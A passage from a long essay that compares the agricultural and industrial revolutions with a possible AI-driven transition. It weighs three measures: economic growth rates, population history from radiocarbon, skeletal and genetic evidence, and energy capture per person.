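Hanson's extrapolation, which Karnofsky quotes on Cold Takes, is a doubling time of two weeks or less. Hanson also considered a "slow" case in which output doubles every two years. Even that is growth of 41 percent a year, well above Davidson's threshold. Over forty years, the twenty doublings would multiply output a millionfold.

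AI that met Cotra's threshold would match the industrial revolution as she measured it but fall far short of both revolutions as Hanson measured them. In percentage points, it would far exceed the industrial revolution, which on Cotra's figures added 0.9 points to yearly growth, while a tenfold increase in the growth rate today would add 29. Ratios seem better for comparing periods whose growth rates differ so much, but they require each new revolution to add more percentage points than the last to count as equally large.

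### How automation could speed up growth

Davidson's main argument starts from Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas. From about 1880, people in the richer countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children. Extra output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies settled at around 2 percent a year per person. If AI could do the work of people, including research, the feedback could resume, because an economy can turn extra output into extra computers and robots much faster than into extra adults.

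Suppose that machines can do every job and that $100 of machinery produces $40 of output a year. Owners reinvest a fifth of the output, or $8, and $5 of machinery wears out, so the stock of machinery and output both grow by 3 percent a year. If better designs then double what each machine produces, output is $80, investment is $16, and growth rises to 11 percent. Growth reaches 30 percent once each machine produces about 4.4 times as much as at the start, even without counting the direct gain from the improved designs.

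In today's economy, machines need people to run them. If a factory owner doubles the number of machines but not the number of workers, output rises by much less than double, and further investment soon stops paying. In the calculation, machines replace the workers too, so each new machine is as useful as the last. If machines also do the research, their designs improve faster as the number of machines grows.

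Erdil and Besiroglu found that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. They gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, but warned that this applies the models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Davidson considered such growth plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation plausible, since the number of researchers has grown exponentially for eighty years while income per person has grown only at a constant rate. If ideas keep getting harder to find and population growth slows, economic growth could slow too.

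The loop is most likely to start in AI research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them and are on track to do most AI research within a few years. Preliminary evidence suggests that this could compress years of AI progress into months. Faster AI progress would not by itself make steel or housing production grow faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that robots could, with AI systems designing them and human workers, managed by AI, building them until robots took over that work too.

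### Weak links

The most developed argument against AI reaching this growth rate is that some tasks would become bottlenecks. A builder who gets perfect house plans instantly and for free still has to lay the bricks, and soon only the bricklaying determines how many houses get built. Economists call such tasks weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much this matters. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at a set of tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

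(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero it can't at all. At 1, being infinitely good at a single task would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

Software makes up about 2 percent of US output. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by just 2 percent. If σ is 0.3, the gain would be less than 1 percent. If work that could be done remotely on a computer makes up a third of the economy, infinite productivity at all of it would raise output by less than a fifth when σ is 0.3. These would be one-time gains. Ten years of 30 percent growth would raise output almost fourteenfold.

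The result depends heavily on σ. Automating all cognitive work raises output by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. The calculation also holds the other two thirds of the economy fixed, though they would change if free cognitive labour led to better robots.

Jones and Tonetti therefore also built a model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. They simulated two futures for US income per person:

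- If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without the acceleration.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

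In the second future, growth passes Davidson's threshold as it rises toward infinity. Two of the leading proponents of weak links therefore have a scenario with explosive growth, and they differ from Davidson mostly on how soon the last tasks can be automated and whether some never will be. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, automating the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which is 0.5 percent a year in the model.

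The historical evidence behind the model is suggestive but shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of American productivity growth since 1950 would have been lost if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". When they halved ChatGPT's estimates, the minimum amount by which machines had improved faster than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They label the paper preliminary.

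Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide what to compute. He still thinks it quite possible that AI will raise growth once it removes the vast majority of weak links.

Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the timing. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes, and that growth will therefore reach at least 30 percent by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a new model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

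### Forecasts that assume very capable AI

Davidson looked for expert forecasts of growth up to 2100 and found a survey in which every expert was at least 90 percent confident that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year. He gave the survey little weight, partly because nobody had asked the experts to think about advanced AI.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues put this question to 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as a person would. Autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives the median forecasts of yearly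 US growth for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even the AI experts' median forecast is about a sixth of Davidson's threshold. Economists expect growth close to the postwar boom's average of about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. They gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

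The reason economists gave most often was slow adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. There is some sign of this already. Xinhua reports that the OECD found that fewer than a tenth of people use AI intensively at work every day, and that most firms with AI have yet to reorganise around it. Economists also mentioned physical limits, such as shortages of energy and chips and the time it takes to build data centres, as well as ageing populations, trade wars and possible unrest.

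These forecasts are strong evidence that few economists expect explosive growth, but weaker evidence about whether it will happen. Growth of 30 percent has no precedent, so a record of accurate short-term predictions may not help much in forecasting it. Individual answers varied widely, and some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, where the researchers capped their combined distributions. Respondents disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would advance. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the same disagreement largely to weak links.

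Published scenarios differ even more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates amount to about 0.12 percent of extra output a year for ten years. In a scenario from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth rises from 2 to 18 percent as machines take over all work within twenty years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30 percent or more by the end of this decade.

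The threshold is high. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, growth stays below 20 percent, the bottom of Cotra's range, even though machines do every job in the economy.

### Goods that output statistics miss

Output statistics record what people pay. If a million families each spend $1,000 a year on a tutor and then switch to a free AI tutor that teaches better, spending on tutoring falls by $1 billion. The families will probably spend the money on something else, but the better teaching may never appear in the figures.

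Statisticians weight each product by its share of spending, so output of a product that becomes much cheaper can grow quickly while adding little to measured economic growth. Jones's figure for transistors implies growth of about 45 percent a year for fifty years, well above Davidson's threshold, but US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year over the same period.

The same weighting applies when growth is confined to one sector. If a sector makes up 5 percent of the economy and doubles its production every year while everything else grows by 2 percent, the whole economy grows by 6.9 percent in the first year. If the sector's prices stay the same, it soon outgrows the rest of the economy, and total growth passes 30 percent within five years. If its prices halve every year instead, its share of spending stays at 5 percent, and total growth stays at 6.9 percent however long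 the doubling continues. The outcome depends on how much more of the product people want. Economists call the second case a weak link, so low measured growth in that case partly reflects the economy itself and is only partly a flaw in the statistics.

New products are harder to account for. DeLong's fourfold allowance for them, spread over the two centuries since 1800, adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. If AI brought equally large gains from new goods in ten years, the same allowance would add about 15 points a year, enough to raise a measured growth rate of 13 percent to an adjusted rate of 30 percent. Whether AI met the threshold would then depend on the size of the allowance.

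*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests tracking physical growth in factories, buildings and manufactured goods, which is easier to measure and avoids the problem of valuing new products. But this measure would miss almost all the value of a cure for cancer or a free tutor.

Output could also grow explosively without benefiting people much. Investment counts as output, so an economy in which robots mainly built power stations and chip factories for more robots could grow by 30 percent a year, meeting Davidson's threshold, while households consumed no more than before.

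### A society remade at 3 percent growth

The world that the surveyed economists describe would count as ordinary under the growth threshold. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI would outperform people at most tasks, write prize-winning books and run its own laboratories. The economists expect growth of 3.5 percent in that scenario, but they also expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050 and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth. If they are right, this AI would fall far short of Davidson's test. It might also fail Cotra's, but she counted what AI could do if people used it wherever it was profitable, so it could still pass if slow adoption is all that holds growth back.

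Growth can't be the only measure, because who works, who owns things and who makes decisions can all change while total output carries on as before, as in the imaginary republic that replaced its king. Defenders of the threshold could still reasonably doubt forecasts in which AI does most things better than people but growth stays below the threshold. They could reply that such a society would have changed less than it seems, since output should soar if AI were really that capable.

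The most extreme example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes his main expectation that growth will stay at 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Such a transition would be more significant than either revolution, but the last output statistics would not show it.

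## Population: how many people each revolution made possible

As long as an economy is Malthusian, counting people is the simplest way to measure what its technology can do. If a population has doubled and each person eats as much as before, food production has roughly doubled too. The comparison needs no prices or incomes, which helps because nobody knows the dollar value of a forager's day.

Population is a useful measure only while extra output leads to more people. That was broadly true of foragers and farmers, but it stopped being true of industrial societies within a few generations.

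### How good the long-run figures are

Toby Newberry, who wrote the population review for What We Owe the Future, considered ways to estimate how many people were alive in the distant past. Genes carry traces of past population sizes, and larger populations leave more bones, tools and pots. But he thought neither kind of evidence was good enough to estimate world totals, so the long-run series rely on guesswork and are, in his words, "surprisingly poor".

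Newberry prefers HYDE 3.2, a 2017 database that runs from 10,000 BC to 2015, and considers it the most accurate series from 5000 BC onwards. HYDE 3.2 is nearly identical to the series Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, but it uses United Nations data for recent decades and adds some regional estimates. McEvedy and Jones joked that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky". They based their figure for the world before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today.

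Newberry's typical figures for each era come mostly from HYDE. His densities for foragers come from McEvedy and Jones, and he warns that these densities are highly uncertain.

| Era | Typical growth per year | Typical density (people per square km) | Range of density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers, before 10,000 BC | 0% | 0.1 | 0 to 3.5 |
| Farmers, 10,000 BC to 1750 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.03 to 6 |
| Since 1750 | 1% | 20 | 6 to 56 |

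Zero growth for foragers means that their numbers didn't rise lastingly, though they almost certainly went up and down. The 0.1 percent for farmers can't be an average over the whole era, because six million people growing at that rate from 10,000 BC to 1750 would have become more than 700 billion. It presumably describes the later centuries, when growth was faster.

### How much each era multiplied the population

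The world had perhaps six million people just before farming, according to *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, which takes the figure from the demographer Biraben. It had about 1 billion in 1800. It now has about 8.3 billion, according to the United Nations estimate in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026).

| Period | Start | End | Multiplied by | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
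|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1800 | 6 million | 1 billion | 167 | 0.043% | 1,600 years |
| 1800 to 2026 | 1 billion | 8.3 billion | 8.3 | 0.94% | 74 years |

The population grew by a much larger factor under farming than under industry, but industry added more people, about 7.3 billion compared with 1 billion. Industry also raised the average population growth rate about 22-fold. Output growth rose more, by 65-fold in DeLong's figures, because much of the extra output went into higher incomes.

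To multiply the population as much as the industrial revolution did, AI would have to raise it to about 69 billion, and to match the agricultural revolution, to about 1.4 trillion. To match the industrial revolution's jump in the growth rate, AI would have to raise growth from about 1 percent a year today to more than 20 percent. Even the fastest-growing countries grow by only a few percent a year, and no technology could raise the rate that much while people have children in the usual way.

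All the growth between 10,000 BC and 1800 is also attributed to farming in these figures. That is justified only if the number of foragers would have stayed near six million without farming, which some archaeologists now doubt.

### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Charcoal, seeds and bones contain a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate, so laboratories can estimate their age. Because more people leave more remains, archaeologists add up the dated remains from each period and use the total as an index of population size. This index, called the radiocarbon proxy, shows whether a population grew, but not how many people there were.

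Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied the method to 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, correcting for the greater loss of older remains. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, when people there lived by foraging, the population grew by an average of 0.041 percent a year. At that rate it doubled about every 1,700 years and multiplied about 18-fold over the period.

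European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at the same rate, within the margin of error. So did the population of Australia. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not speed up long-run growth, and that the global climate or something in human biology probably determined the growth rate.

In *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*, Silva and Vander Linden (2017) assembled a larger dataset of 14,535 radiocarbon dates from Europe and the Near East. They also found steady population growth of about 0.04 percent a year between 12,000 and 6,000 years ago, with no lasting upswing when farming arrived.

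The forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew more than a hundred times as fast as the hunting economy in Hanson's growth modes (0.0003 percent a year) and about half as fast as his farming economy (0.076 percent). If these foragers were typical of those after the ice age, most of the 246-fold jump in growth rate between the two economies would have happened without farming, and farming would have less than doubled the rate. The jump would then be due more to a warmer and steadier climate, or to something even earlier, than to farming.

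But Hanson's hunting rate is an average over two million years, including every ice age and population crash. A rate of 0.04 percent can't have lasted nearly that long. Projected back from the 1 billion people of 1800, it implies that only a few people were alive 50,000 years ago. The foragers in the study may also have been unusual, since people had reached the Americas at most a few thousand years earlier and still had land to fill.

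Zahid and colleagues checked their result against published estimates of world population, which gave similar rates for each continent. As they say, this check is completely independent of the radiocarbon dates, but the published estimates are the same sort of educated guesses that Newberry found so poor.

### More births, and more deaths

The evidence from skeletons differs from that of radiocarbon dates. A population with many births has many young people, so a larger share of its dead are young. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared 101 European cemeteries from before and after farming. They left out children under five, whose remains are often missing, and calculated the share of the other skeletons that belonged to people aged 5 to 19. The median was 16 percent among foragers and 27 percent among farmers.

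*When the world's population took off* interprets the same signal, found in cemeteries in many parts of the world, as an increase of about two births per woman. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports a much larger estimated increase for the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, from 4.5 to 10 births per woman.

Cemeteries can show that births increased, but not whether deaths did too. Zahid and colleagues calculated that if ancient foragers survived about as well as modern ones do, women needed to average 4.11 births for the population to grow by 0.04 percent a year. An average of 4.15 would have doubled that growth rate. By the same arithmetic, two extra births per woman with no change in deaths would make a population grow by roughly 1.5 percent a year, or about three-million-fold in a millennium. Deaths must therefore have caught up with births fairly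 soon.

Genes are a third source of evidence on past population growth. Two people's maternal lines lead back to a shared ancestor, who tends to have lived more recently if the population was small. By dating many of these ancestors, geneticists can estimate when a population grew. Gignoux, Henn and Mountain did this in 2011, and What We Owe the Future quotes their finding that farming brought a "fivefold increase in population growth" over earlier expansions of foragers.

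Their sample was small, at 425 people according to Hawks (2011) in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*. He was impressed by the result for western Africa, where the population rose sharply about 4,600 years ago, close to the start of farming there. He was less convinced by the result for Europe, because the ancestors of today's Europeans may have lived elsewhere at the time.

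Larger samples have not settled the matter. Miller, Manica and Amos (2018), in *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, used mitochondrial DNA from more than 1,700 people in 20 populations and found no growth that coincided with the arrival of farming. All 20 populations had changed in size, but mostly much earlier. The researchers acknowledge that mitochondrial DNA may change too slowly to show such recent growth.

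*Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time* dates the start of a long expansion to about 13,000 years ago, as the climate warmed. It proposes that population growth created the need for farming. Downey and colleagues argue against this order for Europe, because cemeteries there show no growth among foragers before farming arrived.

The fivefold estimate compares farmers with foragers who were already expanding, while Hanson's much larger jump compares farmers with foragers over the very long run. The fivefold estimate therefore does not confirm Hanson's figure, even if it is right.

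### Booms and busts

Population growth after farming arrived was often fast and brief. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes a common pattern in which a region's population rose sharply after the first farmers came, then fell within a few hundred years. More booms and busts followed, but the overall trend was upward.

Downey and colleagues found the same pattern in 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 European regions. The radiocarbon proxy normally gives every occupied site the same weight, but they estimated that a farming settlement held two to eight times as many people as a foraging one. The pattern remained when they adjusted for this difference.

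Their correction is also a problem for the claim that farmers and foragers grew equally fast. If a population moves from camps of 30 people into the same number of villages of 150, an index that counts sites shows no change. A hidden two- to eightfold increase, spread over four thousand years, would add between 0.02 and 0.05 percentage points to yearly growth. That could raise the growth rate from 0.04 percent to between 0.06 and 0.09 percent, close to Hanson's rate for farming.

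The population declines that followed the early growth under farming are less certain than the growth itself. Silva and Vander Linden noticed that numbers in one region often dipped just as farming reached the next, so some people may have moved there. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* finds no steep fall after farming in central Europe or southern Scandinavia. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, found declines in several separate parts of the world but not everywhere, and suspect local causes.

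Some of the declines were real, though. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* links a population collapse there to pollen showing that forest grew back between 2900 and 2500 BC. Forests also returned after the Black Death, when people abandoned fields and pastures.

The Japanese island of Kyushu provides some of the better evidence for faster growth. In *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*, Crema and Shoda (2021) studied 288 dates from around the time migrants from Korea introduced rice farming. In their preferred models, growth rose from about zero to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent a year around 700 BC. A model with no change in growth fitted almost as well, so the result is only suggestive.

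Migration complicates all of these cases. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled the two groups competing for the same land in Kyushu, Denmark and eastern Spain. Farmers came to outnumber foragers within about 175 years in Spain, and in a little over 400 years in Kyushu and Denmark. The model's growth rates for farmers include new arrivals, and some foragers took up farming, so the number of farmers in a region can grow much faster than the world's population.

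### What the radiocarbon proxy measures

Recorded forager populations mostly grew far faster than 0.04 percent a year. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, collected rates of 1.4 to 2 percent for four groups, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ache of Paraguay, and 0.26 percent for the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa. At 1 percent a year, 100 foragers would become billions in less than 2,000 years, which has never happened.

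Tallavaara and Jørgensen think that forager populations repeatedly grew quickly and then crashed. Tax records of the Sámi people in northern Norway and Finland, who were still mainly hunters, show growth of 1 to 3 percent a year followed by steep falls. One of these falls came between 1645 and 1655, when the Sámi complained that game was scarce and people were hungry.

The researchers then tested whether the radiocarbon proxy could detect swings like these. They drew 5,000 imaginary dates from a simulated population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, added realistic laboratory errors, and analysed the dates as archaeologists would. The analysis recovered only the population's long-run average size, which depended on how much food the environment could provide. The swings disappeared, so a population that boomed and crashed around a steady average looked almost constant.

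If they are right, 0.04 percent is the growth rate of carrying capacity, the number of people that the land can feed with the methods they have. Zahid and colleagues' finding would then mean that carrying capacity rose at similar average rates for foragers and farmers. We could learn little from it about how quickly either group could grow.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen go further and argue that the ceiling for foragers can rise only if nature becomes more productive. In *A model of long-term population growth*, by contrast, Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024) allow better tools or better ways of cooperating to raise the ceiling for foragers as well as farmers. In their model, a burst of growth follows each improvement and fades as the population nears the new ceiling. They ask whether the burst that came with farming was a revolution or only one example of this general process.

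### A higher ceiling or faster growth

A sudden rise in the number of people the land can feed can look like thousands of years of slow growth. Suppose a valley feeds 1,000 foragers, and farming allows it to feed 10,000. The population grows by 1 percent a year, fills the valley in about 230 years and then stops growing. An archaeologist who averages the growth over 5,000 years finds a rate of 0.046 percent a year. A neighbouring valley where the climate gradually improved, and foragers became ten times as numerous over the same 5,000 years, would have the same average.

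Equal long-run growth rates show that something other than farming could raise populations just as fast, at least for a time, but they don't show that farming made no difference. In Wyoming and Colorado, growth levelled off about 6,000 years ago, and the population later declined. The foragers there may have reached their maximum population, although migration could also explain the change. There is no sign of such a pause across the continent as a whole.

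The claim that farming raised the number of people the land could support is easier to defend than the claim that it raised the population growth rate. Silva and Vander Linden found that populations in the Near East grew by only about 0.004 to 0.01 percent a year before farming, then began a long, steady rise, which the researchers attribute to a higher carrying capacity. Freeman and colleagues report that most researchers accept a similar explanation elsewhere, with births and deaths moving back toward balance within a few centuries.

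Newberry's densities give a rough idea of how far the maximum population rose. By 1750 the world had about 6 people per square kilometre, 60 times the typical density he gives for foragers. Even if foragers everywhere had lived at his highest density, 3.5 people per square kilometre, the world would have held little more than half its 1750 population. A climate that suited foragers could have produced some of the 167-fold increase before 1800, but hardly most of it.

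On this evidence, the agricultural revolution greatly increased the number of people the land could support. It is still unclear whether it also had a lasting effect on the rate of population growth. To match it, AI would have to make it possible to support tens of times as many people, but it would not have to make the population grow faster for more than a few centuries.

### Why falling birth rates break the measure

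Industry also raised the number of people the world could support, but population stopped growing to match. In DeLong's figures without the adjustment for new goods, output grew 19-fold in the twentieth century alone, more than twice as much as population has grown since 1800. A Malthusian population would have grown enough to absorb nearly all of that output.

Women worldwide had an average of 3.3 children in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, or slightly more where death rates are higher. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In its *World Population Prospects 2024*, it put the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier.

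The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to peak sooner, in 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). They estimate a peak of 9 billion people and a 2026 fertility rate of about 2.2 births per woman or lower, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 红星新闻. That rate is probably just below the replacement level for the world as a whole. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports their caution that the exact year fertility falls below replacement is uncertain, because the gap is only a few hundredths of a child and the statistics are less precise than that.

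Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a falling trend in fertility in 219 countries and territories, both rich and poor, and no clear sign of a lasting recovery in any of them. Wealth alone therefore does not explain the decline, and there is little reason to expect a baby boom if AI made everyone much richer.

The world's population is 8.3 billion today, so a peak of 9 billion would be an increase of 8 percent, and a peak of 10.3 billion would be an increase of 24 percent. Measured by population, almost any AI transition this century would look trivial next to either revolution. That is a good reason to stop using this measure for industrial societies, where population now depends on how many children people want and feel able to raise and no longer shows how many people technology could support.

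### Counting AI workers

Population could become a useful measure again if it included AI systems. Davidson already treats them much like extra people in his argument for explosive growth, in which they would restart Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas. Karnofsky makes a similar case on Cold Takes, with a thought experiment about a machine that instantly copies people.

Counting AI workers as part of the population would make the earlier targets reachable in theory. Matching industry's 8.3-fold increase would take about 61 billion AI workers alongside today's 8.3 billion people. A million AI workers, doubling in number every year, would pass that total in 16 years. Matching farming's 167-fold increase would take five more years.

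An AI workforce might even be Malthusian. If companies run another copy of a system whenever it would earn more than its chips and electricity cost, the number of copies would rise until each one barely pays for itself, much as farming populations grew until each person had just enough grain. The size of the AI population would again track what the economy could produce.

The case for counting AI workers as population is strongest when population stands for labour or a supply of ideas. It is weaker when population stands for the number of lives a revolution made possible, because an AI worker adds to that number only if it has a life in the relevant sense. Somebody could accept Davidson's economics and still count only the 8.3 billion humans as inhabitants of a world with 61 billion AI workers.

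Counting AIs is difficult even if only their work matters. One AI system can run as thousands of copies at once, and a fast copy may do the work of several slow ones. Counting human-equivalent hours of work would account for differences in speed, but not for copies that think alike. Kremer assumed that each extra person has the same chance of having a useful idea, but a million copies of one researcher may mostly have the same ideas, so they could add far less to invention than a million different people.

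## Energy capture: how much power people commanded

Counting people shows how many lives a technology can support, but not how much each person can do. A farmer with an ox ploughs more land than a farmer with a hoe, and a tractor driver ploughs more than either. The historian Ian Morris measures this difference by energy capture, which he counts in kilocalories per person per day. (Food labels usually call a kilocalorie a calorie.)

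Energy capture includes food, animal feed, fuel, wind and water power, and the raw materials for houses, clothes, pots and metalwork. Morris uses it as one of four parts of an index of social development, and he later based a theory of moral values on it.

### Food and everything else

The distinction between food and other energy matters because food intake has limits, as *Social Development* (Morris 2010) explains. People who get much less than 2,000 kilocalories of food a day for long become unable to work and die early, while people who eat much more than 3,000 become obese. Richer people can switch from grain to meat, which takes about ten calories of feed for each calorie of meat, but even a meat-rich modern diet uses only about 10,000 kilocalories a day, including feed.

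People can eat only so much, but they can use far more energy in other ways. The simplest tropical foragers capture as little as 4,000 to 5,000 kilocalories per person per day, including food, while Americans captured about 230,000 in 2000. The American figure is equivalent to running about eleven one-kilowatt heaters day and night for each person.

Morris accepts that economists have much better figures for income than for energy, at least for recent times. He prefers energy for comparisons across millennia because the ways people made a living changed so much. Most peasants, for example, cut their own firewood and grew their own food without anyone recording a sale. Energy use can still be compared across such changes because a kilocalorie of heat is the same amount of energy whether it comes from a campfire or a gas boiler.

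Measuring energy also complicates the Malthusian account of farming, which holds for food but not for everything else. People had few ways of turning sturdier houses or better pots into food, so farming societies could accumulate these goods, and capture more energy per person, even if nobody ate better. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, archaeologists found flimsy huts from about 12,000 BC beneath a small but solid mudbrick house from about 8000 BC. By 4500 BC, a fairly typical house at Tell Madhhur in Iraq covered 170 square metres.

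### Cook's stages and Morris's dates

The geoscientist Earl Cook published the first long-run estimates in 1971. He thought foragers used about 2,000 kilocalories a day on top of their food, early farmers 8,000 and the most advanced farmers 20,000. Morris started with Cook's totals and adjusted them using archaeology, wage records and studies of recent societies.

Most of Morris's figures below are for the Western "core", the most developed of the societies descended from the first farmers of the Middle East. The core lay around the eastern Mediterranean until about 1400, and for a few centuries it also included Roman Italy. It then moved north and west, and by 2000 it was in the United States.

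| Date | Morris (kilocalories per person per day) | Cook |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BC | 4,000 | |
| 10,000 BC | 5,000 | |
| 8000 BC | 6,000 | |
| 5000 BC | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| 3000 BC | 12,000 | |
| 1000 BC | 20,000 | |
| AD 1 | 31,000 | |
| 700 | 25,000 | |
| 1400 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| 1700 | 32,000 | |
| 1800 | 38,000 | |
| 1860 | | 77,000 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | |
| 1970s | | 230,000 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | |

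Between 10,000 BC and 1800, energy capture per person rose nearly eightfold, by an average of 0.017 percent a year. Between 1800 and 2000 it rose sixfold, by an average of 0.9 percent a year. The total increase was therefore similar in the two periods, but the annual growth rate was about fifty times as high in the second. The doubling time fell from about 4,000 years to 77.

Whether the farming or the industrial era had the larger total increase in energy capture depends on the date that separates them. If the industrial era starts in 1700 instead of 1800, energy capture grew 6.4-fold in the farming era and 7.2-fold in the industrial era.

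Only a little of the farming era's increase in energy capture came with the adoption of farming. Morris places the Middle East's change from wild to domesticated food between about 9600 and 7500 BC, and his figures rise by only about a quarter in that time. Energy capture then tripled between 4000 BC and AD 1, as ploughs, ox-carts, metal tools, cities and states spread. On this measure, the "agricultural revolution" was a large event only if the term covers the 8,000 years after the change to farming as well as the change itself.

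Foragers' energy capture was already growing before they took up farming. In Morris's table, it rises by a quarter between 14,000 and 10,000 BC, as the climate warmed and people built larger huts. That is about 0.006 percent a year, about a third of the rate during the farming era. But over the previous two million years, energy capture had grown hundreds of times more slowly than it did under farming.

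### The ceiling on farming societies

Energy capture in the Western core peaked under the Roman Empire at about 31,000 kilocalories, of which perhaps 25,000 was not food. It then fell and did not pass that level until the seventeenth century. Morris thinks the Roman level was close to the most any society could capture without fossil fuels.

The economic historian E. A. Wrigley explains in a VoxEU article what limited energy use before industry. Nearly all energy came from plants, which provided wood for heat and food for the people and animals that did most of the heavy work. Plants capture less than 0.5 percent of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them, and the amount of land is fixed.

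Every use of energy therefore competed with every other for land. Suppose a parish has 1,000 acres, with 500 under grain, 200 under hay for its horses and 300 under trees for charcoal. If its blacksmiths want twice as much charcoal, they need another 300 acres of trees, which must come from the land under grain or hay. Wrigley calculates that using charcoal to make iron on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with woodland.

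Coal gave people energy without using up any of the year's harvest, because it is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years. It easily replaced wood for heating homes, salt pans and dye vats, but ironmakers took longer to adopt it because its impurities spoiled the metal. Until the early eighteenth century coal could provide only heat, and people still relied mostly on muscle to move things. The steam engine turned heat into motion, so coal could then be used to pump water, spin cotton and pull trains.

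Eventually this extra energy also produced more food. Railways and steamships carried grain from places with plenty, and factories made fertiliser. According to Morris, this conversion of other energy into food freed people from the Malthusian economy.

Coal consumption per head in England doubled about every fifty years from the 1560s to the 1850s, at what Wrigley calls a remarkably uniform rate, so it did not jump when the industrial revolution began. Growth in total energy use did speed up, from about 0.7 percent a year between the 1560s and the 1700s to 2.5 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century. This was partly because coal's share of the total grew from a tenth to more than nine tenths, and partly because the population grew faster. Coal's growing share resembles the slow takeover by a new sector in Hanson's growth modes.

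### Total energy and energy per person

England's population grew a great deal during these three centuries, so total energy use grew much more than energy use per person.

| England and Wales | 1560s | 1850s | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.0 million | 16.7 million | 5.5 |
| Total energy (terajoules a year) | 65,130 | 1,835,300 | 28 |
| Energy per person (kilocalories a day) | 14,000 | 72,000 | 5.1 |

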